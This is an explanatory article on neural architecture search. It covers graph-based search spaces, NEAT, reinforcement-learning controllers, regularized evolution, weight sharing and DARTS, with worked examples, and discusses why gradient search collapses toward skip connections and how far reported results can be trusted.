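# Neural architecture search: how algorithms design neural networks, and how far the results can be trusted

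## What a network architecture is and what it means to search for one

Neural architecture search uses algorithms to choose the structure of a neural network: which operations it applies to its input, in what order, and how they are connected. For most of the history of machine learning, people made these choices by hand, and they still make many of them. The choices matter a lot. In the survey *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2023) name data and computing power as factors too, but still call the design of the network crucial. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, go further and credit new architectures with every major leap in the field, from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, to transformers, in which each position in a text can draw directly on other positions. That probably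 gives architecture too much credit, since data and computing power grew over the same years.

A person who adds a component to a network can usually give a reason that others can dispute, whereas a search program keeps a component because networks containing it scored well. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote a hypothesis for every design they proposed, but a score still determined which design ranked first. Anyone who uses such a network is therefore relying on the score and the procedure that produced it. They have to ask how much the search contributed, in what sense the network is new, and which tests to rerun because a machine chose the structure.

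The earliest work of this kind known to Elsken, Metzen and Hutter when they wrote their 2018 survey, *Neural Architecture Search*, dates from 1989 and used evolution to design small networks. The topic became mainstream after 2017, and researchers used reinforcement learning, evolution and gradient descent to look for "cells", small graphs of operations that a program finds once and then stacks many times to form an image model. Since about 2023 researchers have also used language models, and in some systems the models write new architectures directly as program code.

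### A network as a graph

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the colour values of an image's pixels, and turns them step by step into other numbers, such as a score for each possible label. One can draw the steps as a directed graph, meaning a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, a widely used search method, let each node hold a set of values and each edge carry an operation, which transforms the values at the arrow's tail before they reach its head. A node inside the graph adds up whatever arrives:

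$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}\left(x^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ stands for the values at node $i$, and $o^{(i,j)}$ for the operation on the edge from node $i$ to node $j$. The condition $i<j$ makes every arrow run from a lower-numbered node to a higher-numbered one, so the graph has no loops. (A recurrent network, which reads a text one step at a time, applies the same graph again at each step and carries some values forward.)

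The list of operations is usually short. A convolution computes each output value from a small patch of the input, using the same weights at every position. Pooling replaces a patch with its average or maximum. The identity operation, also called a skip connection, passes values on unchanged. The zero operation outputs only zeros, which is equivalent to having no edge. Including it lets a program decide which nodes to connect by choosing an operation for every edge.

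A convolution alone is a linear operation, and a sequence of linear operations is equivalent to a single one. For example, tripling a number and then doubling it is the same as multiplying it by six. Deep networks therefore need nonlinear activation functions between their linear operations to do more than a single linear operation could. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; the sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh into the range from -1 to 1. With a ReLU between the tripling and the doubling, an input of 2 gives 12 and an input of -2 gives 0, which no single multiplication can do. Some searches can choose the activation function, while others cannot. When Liu, Simonyan and Yang searched for recurrent networks, the options included tanh, ReLU and sigmoid. In *NAS-Bench-201*, a collection of small image networks that Dong and Yang (2020)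 built for comparing search methods, every convolution comes with a ReLU that the search cannot remove.

White and colleagues point out that some well-known search spaces put the operations on the nodes of the graph and let the edges carry the values, the reverse of the DARTS convention. A graph often shows only part of a network. Dong and Yang, for example, vary only the cell. They fix the overall layout, called the macro-structure, as three stages of five stacked cells each, with connecting layers between the stages.

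### Architecture, weights and training recipe

The graph determines which operations the network performs, but not the numbers they use, called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Two networks with the same architecture can have entirely different weights and behave differently.

Everything else about training belongs to the training recipe. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) list its parts: the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights), the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and its schedule, data augmentation such as flipping images at random, the batch size (how many examples go into one adjustment), and the number of epochs, or passes through the data.

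White and colleagues write the search problem in a form that keeps architecture and weights apart:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\left(w^*(a), a\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

The right-hand part describes training, where the goal is to find the weights $w^*(a)$ that give architecture $a$ the lowest loss, or error, on the training data. The left-hand part describes the search, where the goal is to find the architecture in the search space $\mathcal{A}$ whose trained version has the lowest loss on separate validation data. In practice nobody solves either part exactly. Training stops after a set number of epochs, and the search stops when its budget runs out.

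The formula leaves out the training recipe, but the goal is to find the architecture with the highest validation accuracy *when trained with a particular pipeline*, and a different pipeline may produce a different winner. If one group trains its network for longer than another group does, or with better augmentation, we can learn little about the two architectures from the gap between their results. Dong and Yang train every candidate in the same way, for 200 epochs in batches of 256 images, with a learning rate that falls from 0.1 to 0. This makes the comparison cleaner, though a fixed recipe may still suit some architectures better than others. Jeong and colleagues let the recipe vary instead. Swapping parts of a network can change its size and with it the best learning rate, so their search may also rescale the learning rate by one of five factors, which means it selects part of the recipe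 along with the architecture.

Some architecture searches keep the connections and operations fixed and vary only depth, width and image resolution. White and colleagues remark that one could just as well call this hyperparameter tuning, which means adjusting a model's settings.

### The three parts of a search

Elsken and colleagues divide every method into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance, and most later work uses their division. The search space is the set of architectures the search can produce. The search strategy is the rule for picking which architecture to try next. Performance estimation is how each candidate is scored, which can range from full training to a substitute that takes little compute. The division fits some methods badly, and White and colleagues make an exception for the large family of "one-shot" methods, which train a single big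 network containing all the candidates, so that picking and scoring happen together.

A cell with three nodes (an input, a middle node and an output) gives a search space small enough to search by hand. It has three edges, which run from input to middle, middle to output, and input to output. Each edge carries one of three operations: zero, identity, or convolution with a ReLU. The whole search space therefore contains $3^3 = 27$ candidates. Dong and Yang's cell follows the same rule with four nodes, six edges and five operations, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ candidates.

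Five of the 27 candidates have no path from input to output, so no data gets through. Many of the other 22 are duplicates. For instance, an identity followed by a convolution computes the same thing as a convolution followed by an identity. Removing the duplicates leaves eight different computations.

The search scores a candidate by putting copies of its cell into a fixed network that sorts pictures into ten kinds, training that network with a fixed procedure, and measuring its accuracy on validation pictures. A simple strategy starts with any cell, tries every change to a single edge, moves to the best result, and repeats until no change improves the score. The table shows the first round, with invented scores and the starting cell in the top row.

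| Input to middle | Middle to output | Input to output | Validation accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| convolution | convolution | zero | 88% |
| convolution | convolution | identity | 91% |
| convolution | convolution | convolution | 90% |
| identity | convolution | zero | 85% |
| convolution | identity | zero | 84% |
| zero | convolution | zero | 10% |
| convolution | zero | zero | 10% |

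The two candidates at 10% have no working path, so they do no better than guessing among ten kinds. The search moves to the candidate at 91%, which sends the input through two convolutions and then adds the original input to the result. The first round already scored two of this candidate's six neighbours, so only four need training. If none of the four beats 91%, the search stops and returns the cell after 11 trainings, instead of the 27 needed to try every candidate.

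Nothing guarantees that the best of the 27 was among those 11. Trying every architecture would settle it. Dong and Yang did this for 15,625 small networks, but it is infeasible in the DARTS space, which White and colleagues put at about $10^{18}$ architectures. No strategy can find an architecture outside its search space. This search could never have returned a cell with pooling, because pooling was not one of the available operations. The people who chose those operations had also made the winning pattern easy to reach. That pattern adds a layer's input back to its output, which is the idea behind residual networks, which people designed by hand. According to White and colleagues, a small space with many hand-picked decisions makes good networks easier to find but truly novel ones less likely.

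### Data, seeds and scores

The 91% in the example is probably a little too high. The search picked that candidate because it had the highest score, and good luck raises a candidate's chance of scoring highest. Careful researchers therefore split the data three ways. They use training data to set the weights, validation data to guide the search, and test data only after the choice is final. If they use the test set to choose between candidates, it becomes a second validation set. Liu, Simonyan and Yang state that they never used the test set to search or to select, and the pipeline of Jeong and colleagues never receives test scores.

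A network's score depends partly on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) warns that the score from a single training run is therefore subject to random fluctuation. In the table above, the candidates at 85% and 84% compute the same thing (a single convolution), so the gap between them can only be chance. The remedy is to repeat both the search and the final training with other seeds, since a search with a different seed may return a different architecture. The DARTS experiments ran the search four times with different seeds and kept the best cell by validation performance. Repeats cost money, so researchers often run only a few. Jeong and colleagues report their main results from one seed and add nine more seeds on six of their tasks.

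Researchers often use two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). It has no validation set, so researchers take one from the training images; Dong and Yang split the 50,000 in half. ImageNet has more than 14 million labelled images, and its best-known contest uses a thousand classes. Because training on ImageNet is slow, many researchers search on CIFAR-10 and try only the winning architecture on ImageNet. Others use a reduced version of ImageNet. Dong and Yang, for example, use one with 120 classes and images of 16 by 16 pixels.

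For networks that predict text, the usual score is perplexity. If a model assigns probability $p$ to a text of $M$ words, its perplexity is

$$2^{-\frac{1}{M}\log_2 p}$$

Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 as it reads. The product is 1/256, or $2^{-8}$. Dividing the 8 by the number of words gives 2, so the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a text from the University of Washington, explains perplexity as a branching factor, meaning that on average this model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, with perfect prediction giving 1 and blind guessing giving the size of the vocabulary.

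Full training takes a lot of computation, so many searches instead rank candidates by a proxy score, such as one from a smaller model or a shorter training run. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose four networks finish in the order P, Q, R, S after full training, and a short run puts them in the order P, R, Q, S. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on the order of Q and R, so tau is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. Tau gives every pair equal weight, but mistakes at the top of the ranking matter more in a search. If the short run had swapped P and Q instead, tau would still be 0.67, but the search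 would have kept Q even though P was better.

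## How algorithms search a space that people have defined

The search in the three-node example trained every cell that differed from its current one by a single edge before it moved. In a larger space this soon takes too much computation, because a cell with more edges has more neighbours and each neighbour needs its own training run. Researchers have tried to reduce the computation by choosing more carefully which network to try next, and by letting many candidates share one set of weights. People still define the search space in all of these methods.

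### NEAT: evolving a graph together with its weights

Neuroevolution uses evolution to produce neural networks. Traditionally, people fixed the graph in advance and evolved only the weights. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, which evolves the graph and the weights together, without gradient training. NEAT keeps a population of networks (150 in most of the paper's experiments), scores each on a task, and fills the next generation with mutated copies and crosses of the better ones.

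Each network has a genome of node genes and connection genes. The node genes list the inputs, outputs and hidden nodes. Each connection gene records where the connection starts and ends, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an identifying number. A mutation can change weights, connect two unconnected nodes, or add a node. To add a node, the algorithm switches off an existing connection and puts the new node in its place, with one connection in and one out. The incoming connection gets a weight of 1 and the outgoing one gets the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly at first.

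Crossing two parents is harder, because the same solution can have many different genomes. Suppose one parent lists its three hidden nodes in the order A, B, C and the other lists equivalent nodes in the order C, B, A. Joining the first part of one list to the last part of the other can give C, B, C, which lacks A. Some earlier researchers gave up on crossing networks for this reason. NEAT avoids the problem by using the identifying numbers as historical markings. When a mutation creates a new connection, the algorithm gives it the next number from a global counter, and all its descendants keep that number. If the same mutation happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. To cross two networks, the algorithm lines up their connection genes by number. For each gene that both parents have, the child gets one of the two copies at random. It also gets any genes that only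 the higher-scoring parent has.

New structure has another problem. A fresh node or connection usually lowers a network's score until evolution has adjusted the weights around it, and by then the network may have died out. NEAT therefore sorts the population into species and makes networks compete mainly within their own species. The distance between two genomes is

$$\delta = \frac{c_1 E}{N} + \frac{c_2 D}{N} + c_3 \overline{W}$$

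Here $D$ is the number of genes that only one of the two networks has and that fall inside the other genome's range of numbers, and $E$ is the number that fall beyond it. $\overline{W}$ is the average weight difference between matching genes, and $N$ is the size of the larger genome, or 1 if both have fewer than 20 genes. In most of the experiments, $c_1$ and $c_2$ were 1, $c_3$ was 0.4, and the distance limit for belonging to the same species was 3. Two small networks with $D=2$, $E=1$ and an average weight difference of 0.5 are 3.2 apart, so they would count as different species. The algorithm then divides each network's score by the size of its species, so a species' share of the next generation depends on its average score, and it cannot take over just by being large.

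Every NEAT run starts with networks that have no hidden nodes, so any structure in the result had to survive selection. On XOR, a small logic problem that needs at least one hidden node, NEAT succeeded in all 100 runs and used 2.35 hidden nodes on average. On the harder task of balancing two poles on a moving cart without information about their speeds, NEAT needed about 33,000 trials, while ESP, a method that evolves weights in a fixed layout, needed about 169,000. But ESP often got stuck and had to restart, and Stanley and Miikkulainen report that the two methods run at similar rates if restarts are excluded.

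They also removed parts of NEAT to see which ones mattered, using an easier version of the pole task that the full method solved in 3,600 trials. Without growth, NEAT failed in 80% of runs. Without species, it took 25,600 trials, but most of the slowdown may come from the random graphs that this version had to start from. Random starts alone raised the count to 23,033 trials. Removing species as well raised the failure rate from 5% to 25%.

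NEAT sets no upper limit on the size of a network, which makes it less restricted than most later methods. People still chose the inputs and outputs and gave every node the same activation function. NEAT's main weakness is that it relies on random mutation to find every weight, which works for a controller with a handful of nodes but is impractical for an image network with millions of weights.

### A controller that learns from the accuracy of its networks

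In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a recurrent neural network, called the controller, to design architectures, and trained the weights of those architectures with ordinary gradient methods. The controller outputs a description of an architecture one item at a time. For each convolutional layer, it outputs the filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 each), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and the earlier layers that supply the layer's input. In some experiments it also outputs the stride, which is how far the filter moves at each step.

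The program then builds the described network, trains it for 50 epochs and measures its validation accuracy. That accuracy serves as the reward. Nobody can differentiate it with respect to the controller's weights, because a discrete choice and a whole training run lie in between. Zoph and Le therefore used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that needs only the rewards and the probabilities of the controller's own choices. It changes the controller's weights $\theta$ in the direction

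$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(R_k-b\right)\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(d_k)$$

where $m$ is the number of architectures in a batch, $P_\theta(d_k)$ is the probability that the controller gives to the whole description $d_k$ of architecture $k$ (the product of the probabilities of its single choices), $R_k$ is the reward of that architecture, and $b$ is a moving average of earlier rewards. If $b$ is 0.80 and a network earns 0.85, the update makes every choice in its description more likely. If it earns 0.75, they all become less likely. Subtracting $b$ leaves the average direction unchanged but makes it much less noisy. The rule cannot tell which choice in a description deserved the credit, so the controller has to learn that from a large number of samples.

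The actual reward was the accuracy cubed, which widens the gaps between good networks. For example, accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 become 0.73 and 0.86. The search trained 12,800 architectures, 800 at a time, on 800 GPUs, the processors used to train neural networks. The best one reached a 3.65% test error on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.74% for the best human design of a similar kind and 3.46% for a newer variant of that design. The 3.65% is partly due to tuning after the search ended, when Zoph and Le adjusted the learning rate and other training settings for the best architecture. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) lists the 3.65% error for a version with 37.4 million weights, and 4.47% for one with 7.1 million.

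Accounts of the cost differ. Zoph and colleagues put it at 28 days on the 800 GPUs, and so does the survey *AutoML* (2019), while White and colleagues give two weeks. The longer figure seems more reliable, since both authors of the original work also signed the 2017 paper. It comes to 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU. (The 2017 paper prints "GPU-hours", which must be a slip.)

The same paper introduced the kind of cell that most later searches used. Zoph and colleagues searched for two cells instead of a whole network. The normal cell keeps the image size, and the reduction cell halves its height and width. Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and consists of five blocks. For each block, the controller chooses two inputs, an operation for each, and whether to add or concatenate the results. These five choices per block add up to 50 for the two cells.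 The search ran on CIFAR-10 for four days on 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days. Because a cell does not depend on the size of the image or the depth of the network, the researchers could stack more copies of it and train the result on ImageNet. This network, NASNet, reached 82.7% accuracy there, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design.

People made many of the decisions behind that result. Zoph and colleagues picked the 13 available operations because they were common in earlier convolutional networks, and set the number of cells and filters by hand. Their training recipe also mattered a great deal. Adding cutout, a form of augmentation that blanks out part of each training image, lowered a small NASNet's CIFAR-10 error from 3.41% to 2.65%. They reported that drawing cells at random from this space did only slightly worse than reinforcement learning.

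### Evolution that discards the oldest network

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, dropped the controller and searched the NASNet space with a much simpler procedure. It begins by training 100 random architectures. It then repeats the following cycle until it has trained 20,000:

1. Draw 25 networks at random from the population and take the most accurate one as the parent.
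2. Copy the parent's architecture and make one random change.
3. Train the new network for 25 epochs, measure its validation accuracy and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest network, whatever its accuracy.

The program usually either replaces one of the copy's operations with another from the list or makes an operation take its input from a different place in the cell. With a probability of 5%, it leaves the copy unchanged and trains the same architecture again.

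The standard version of this algorithm removes the least accurate network in the sample. Real and colleagues explain that they remove the oldest instead because training is noisy. Suppose an architecture that usually reaches 90% accuracy happens to reach 92% once. If only low scores led to removal, this network could stay in the population for the whole experiment, and much of the search would go into variations on a mediocre design. When the program removes networks by age, each one stays for just 100 cycles. While a network has the best score, it becomes the parent in about 22% of cycles (the chance that 25 random draws include it), so good networks still leave many descendants. But its architecture lasts longer only if the program copies and retrains it and the copies also score well. Removal by age therefore favours architectures that train well repeatedly over those that scored well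 once by chance.

Real and colleagues call this explanation speculative. To test it, they built an artificial search space in which noisy scores were the only difficulty, and removal by age did better, as they had expected. It also did better in most of their small experiments on a grey-scale version of CIFAR-10. Removal by age does not eliminate luck entirely, because the algorithm still returns the network with the highest score it recorded. They therefore took the best 20 networks from each run, enlarged them and trained them again.

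Researchers tuned both evolution and reinforcement learning, then ran each five times with the same code for building and training networks. Evolution improved faster early on, but the final accuracies were similar. The evolved networks needed less computation to run. The best one, AmoebaNet-A, had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.34% against NASNet's 3.41%, a gap about the size of the variation between AmoebaNet-A's own training runs. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 82.8% at about NASNet's size and a record 83.9% after people widened it to 469 million weights. Evolution made the search procedure simpler but hardly reduced the computation needed, since each search still occupied 450 GPUs for about a week.

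### Sharing weights between candidates

All these image searches trained each candidate network for a long time, measured its accuracy and discarded its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that keeps the weights. ENAS uses one large graph, now usually called a supernet, that contains every candidate as a part. Each operation at each place in the graph has one set of weights, shared by every candidate that uses that operation there.

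ENAS alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. The program first keeps the controller fixed and goes through the training data once, drawing architectures from the controller and updating the shared weights they use. It then keeps the shared weights fixed and updates the controller for 2,000 steps with REINFORCE, using accuracy on a small batch of validation images as the reward. Scoring a candidate takes moments because it needs no training of its own. At the end, the program draws several architectures, scores each on one batch, and trains only the best from scratch.

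A search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, which Pham and colleagues said was less than a thousandth of the GPU time the earlier controller method needed. The resulting cell had a CIFAR-10 error of 2.89%. For text, they reported a test perplexity of 55.8 on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Liu and colleagues did not match that result, getting 63.1 with the code that Pham and colleagues had released and 58.6 with their own training setup.

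Sharing weights speeds up the search but makes the scores less reliable, because a candidate's accuracy now depends on weights that were also trained for other candidates. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge and that sharing prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance. If all candidates lost about the same amount, their ranking would barely change, but if some lose more than others, the ranking changes and the search can return the wrong one.

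### DARTS: gradient descent on the architecture itself

DARTS keeps the supernet and removes the controller. Every edge carries all the candidate operations at once, and the program learns how much of each to use. If $\alpha_o^{(i,j)}$ is a number attached to operation $o$ on the edge from node $i$ to node $j$, the edge computes

$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp\left(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\right)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp\left(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\right)}\,o(x)$$

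The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For example, if convolution, identity and zero have the values 2, 1 and 0, the edge outputs 67% of the convolution's result plus 24% of its unchanged input, and the zero operation's 9% share adds nothing. All the values start at 0, so every operation begins with an equal share. Since a small change in $\alpha$ now causes a small change in the loss, gradient descent can adjust the architecture the same way it adjusts weights.

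The search problem still has two levels, but the adjustable values $\alpha$ replace the fixed architecture $a$. The program looks for the $\alpha$ with the lowest validation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\left(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\right)$, where $w^*(\alpha)$ are the weights that full training on the training data would give. When Liu and colleagues instead merged the training and validation images and adjusted $\alpha$ and $w$ together, the error rose from 2.76% to 3.56%, probably because the architecture then overfitted the data along with the weights.

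Solving the problem exactly would mean training the supernet to the end after every small change to $\alpha$. DARTS instead takes a single training step and pretends that this is enough:

$$\nabla_\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\left(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\right)\approx\nabla_\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\left(w-\xi\nabla_w\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\ \alpha\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the size of the imagined step. The program updates $\alpha$ in this way, takes a real training step on $w$, and repeats. Setting $\xi$ to zero gives a "first-order" version, which takes less computation but ignores how the weights will change when the architecture does.

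Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has only two variables, $\alpha$ and $w$. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}=\alpha w-2\alpha+1$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}=w^2-2\alpha w+\alpha^2=(w-\alpha)^2$. Training always leads to $w=\alpha$, which turns the validation loss into $(\alpha-1)^2$, so the best choice is $\alpha=1$, with a loss of 0. The first-order version treats $w$ as fixed and computes the gradient as $w-2$, so it settles at $w=\alpha=2$, where the loss is 1. With $\xi=0.5$, a single step solves the training problem exactly, and the search reaches $\alpha=1$. One step is far too little to finish training a real network, but it still helped on CIFAR-10, where the error was 2.76%, against 3.00% for the first-order version.

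Expanding the gradient with the chain rule produces a second term that contains a very large matrix of mixed second derivatives:

$$\nabla_\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w',\alpha)-\xi\,\nabla^2_{\alpha,w}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)\,\nabla_{w'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w',\alpha)$$

where $w'$ stands for the weights after the imagined step. DARTS never computes this matrix. It moves the weights slightly forwards and backwards along $\nabla_{w'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$, computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to $\alpha$ at both points, and divides the difference by the distance between them. The cost then grows with the number of weights plus the number of architecture values, instead of with their product.

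When the search ends, the program turns the mixture into an ordinary network. For each node, it keeps the two incoming operations with the largest shares, from two different earlier nodes, and deletes the rest. It leaves the zero operation out of this comparison. The supernet holds all operations in memory at once, so it has to be small, with 8 cells. The final network has 20 wider cells and trains from scratch for 600 epochs.

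The rounding rule also fixes the size of the space. A DARTS cell has two input nodes and four intermediate nodes. The first intermediate node can choose its two inputs from two earlier nodes, the next from three, then four, then five, which gives $1\times3\times6\times10=180$ wirings. Each node has two incoming edges with seven possible operations each (not counting zero), so it has $7^2=49$ combinations, and four nodes have $49^4=5{,}764{,}801$. Together this makes

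$$180\times49^4=1{,}037{,}664{,}180\approx10^9$$

possible cells. The search picks a normal cell and a reduction cell, so there are about $10^{18}$ pairs, though many of them compute the same thing. The supernet covers all of these with 14 edges and eight operations per cell, or 224 architecture values for the two cells.

To compare their result with cells from the other methods, Liu and colleagues trained the NASNet and AmoebaNet cells in their own setup and reran the ENAS search with its released code.

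| Cell | Search method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 3.1 | 2.83% |
| AmoebaNet-A | regularized evolution | 3,150 | 3.1 | 3.12% |
| ENAS | controller with shared weights | 4 | 4.2 | 2.91% |
| DARTS, first-order | gradient descent | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.00% |
| DARTS, one-step | gradient descent | 4 | 3.3 | 2.76% |

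The searches differ in GPU time by a factor of up to 2,000, while their errors all lie within 0.4 percentage points of each other. The GPUs were not all of the same type, so the times are only roughly comparable. DARTS did less well on ImageNet, with an error of 26.7% against 26.0% for NASNet-A and 25.5% for AmoebaNet-A. The similar results from such different strategies suggest that much of the networks' quality comes from the kind of cell they all searched for.

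### Why gradient search collapses

DARTS worked well on the problem it was developed for, but other researchers soon found that it often returned cells made up mostly of skip connections, which have no weights, so the resulting networks can learn little. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) deliberately produced this failure with reduced search spaces. In one, each edge could carry only a skip connection or a 3×3 separable convolution, a cheaper form of convolution. This should have made the search easier, but the average CIFAR-10 error was 4.42%. In another, each edge could carry either the convolution or an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose the noise for five of the eight operations in a cell.

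Zela and colleagues trained all 81 architectures in a small search space, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to it and then moved away after about 40 epochs, but the supernet's validation error stayed low and did not reveal the problem. The usual remedy of stopping when the validation error rises does not help, because the search minimizes that error.

Zela and colleagues traced the failure to the shape of the loss around the solution. The mixture sits at a low point of the validation loss, and rounding moves it away from that point. The loss rises more where it curves more sharply. Moving a distance $d$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ raises it by roughly $\frac{1}{2}\lambda d^2$. The researchers measured the largest curvature in any direction of $\alpha$, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Across 24 architectures from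 one space, this curvature had a correlation of 0.867 with test error. When it was low, rounding never reduced the supernet's accuracy by much.

Their remedy is to stop the search when the curvature grows too fast. Let $\bar\lambda(i)$ be the largest eigenvalue around epoch $i$, smoothed over five epochs. The search stops if

$$\frac{\bar\lambda(i-5)}{\bar\lambda(i)}<0.75$$

which means that the curvature has grown by more than a third in five epochs, and it returns the architecture from epoch $i-5$. This lowered the average error in all twelve combinations of four spaces and three datasets. With noise as an option, for instance, the CIFAR-10 error fell from 6.95% to 4.17%. Stronger regularization during the search, meaning penalties or distortions that make overfitting harder, had a similar effect. Zela and colleagues recommend running the search four times with different amounts of it and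 keeping the best result. On the original DARTS space this made no real difference for CIFAR-10 (2.95% against 2.91%), but on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the error fell from 20.58% to 18.01%. The original settings seem to have suited CIFAR-10 in particular.

Curvature is an imperfect warning sign, though. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) adds random noise during the search and reports that the eigenvalues still grew, yet the final networks outperformed those from one of the curvature-based remedies. A rule that stops at high curvature would have rejected some of these good networks.

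None of this explains why skip connections in particular tend to win. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search*, looked for the reason in the speed of training. They proved that, for a very wide network and under some simplifying assumptions, each training step multiplies the loss by at most $1-\eta\lambda/4$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ (a different quantity from the curvature above) is proportional to

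$$\sum_{s}\left(p^{\text{conv}}_{s\to\text{last}}\right)^2\prod_{t<s}\left(p^{\text{skip}}_{t\to s}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is an operation's share on an edge, $s$ and $t$ are nodes, and "last" is the final node. The skip connections' shares are multiplied together, while convolutions matter only on the edge into the last node. Doubling the skip shares on three edges into a node multiplies that node's term by 64. Larger skip shares therefore make the loss fall faster, and DARTS increases them because it evaluates an architecture after very little training. The shares on an edge add up to 1, so this reduces the convolutions' shares. As a result, the search selects for fast training rather than accuracy after full training.

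The theorem guarantees only a minimum speed, so it does not prove that networks with more skip connections train faster. Zhou and colleagues tested this by substituting skip connections for 0%, 37.5% or 62.5% of a network's convolutions, and the loss fell faster the more they substituted. Their version of DARTS treats skip connections and other operations as separate groups, penalizes the skip connections more heavily, and encourages long paths through the cell.

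Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, argue instead that the supernet is right to give skip connections large shares and that the mistake is to read those shares as a ranking. They think all edges in a cell estimate roughly the same output, each improving a little on the one before. They tested this by swapping edges in a trained supernet, which lowered its accuracy only from 88% to 81%. Swapping layers in VGG, a network without skip connections, lowered accuracy from 93% to 10%. If the edges do estimate the same output, the input to an edge is already a good estimate, because it combines many earlier results, while the output of one convolution is a poorer estimate. The best mixture therefore gives more weight to the input, which a skip connection passes on unchanged. The skip shares should then grow as the supernet improves, and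 they did.

An operation's large share in the mixture therefore does not show that the finished network needs it. In the space with only skip connections and convolutions, the skip connection had the larger share on 12 of 14 edges, but on half of the edges the supernet did better when Wang and colleagues kept the convolution. They replaced the rounding rule with a program that, for each edge, removes one operation at a time, keeps the one whose removal lowers accuracy most, and then trains the supernet for five more epochs before deciding the next edge. With this change alone, the CIFAR-10 error fell from 3.00% to 2.61%. This is strong evidence that the supernet often contained a good architecture that DARTS failed to select.

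The explanations are largely compatible. Skip connections can gain share both because they speed up training and because they carry good estimates, and in either case the damage appears when the program rounds the mixture. But neither theory of skip connections explains the cells full of noise, because a noise operation doesn't speed up training or carry an estimate. Only the curvature account can help explain those cells.

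### Which methods are still in use

NEAT is still used for control problems, where networks can be small. *TensorNEAT* (2025) presents a version that runs on GPUs and tests it on simulated robots. GPUs work best on many identical calculations, but every NEAT network has a different graph, so the library converts all the networks into arrays of the same shape.

Fully training every candidate that a controller proposes has become hard to justify. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) still lists reinforcement learning as a family of search methods, with a recurrent network or a transformer as the controller. But *Neural Architecture Search for Traffic Prediction* (2026), a survey of searches for models that forecast road traffic, describes it as computationally demanding because each architecture needs a separate evaluation. The survey also covers gradient-based, evolutionary and weight-sharing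 searches. It notes that evolutionary search avoids the biases of DARTS but can still need many evaluations in a large space. One way to reduce the computation is to use evolutionary search to pick candidates from a trained supernet, and *LESS* (2026) offers such a search that takes minutes.

DARTS has many variants, and *LP-NAS* (2026) cites some for recognizing eye movements, for industrial uses and for mobile devices. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes the final step as choosing the operation with the largest weight on each edge, a step that Wang and colleagues found to be unreliable. Collapse also still occurs. In *MIDAS* (2026), a 100-epoch run of plain DARTS again produced many skip connections. The paper's new method, which lets the shares depend on the input instead of using one fixed value per operation, stayed stable over the same period.

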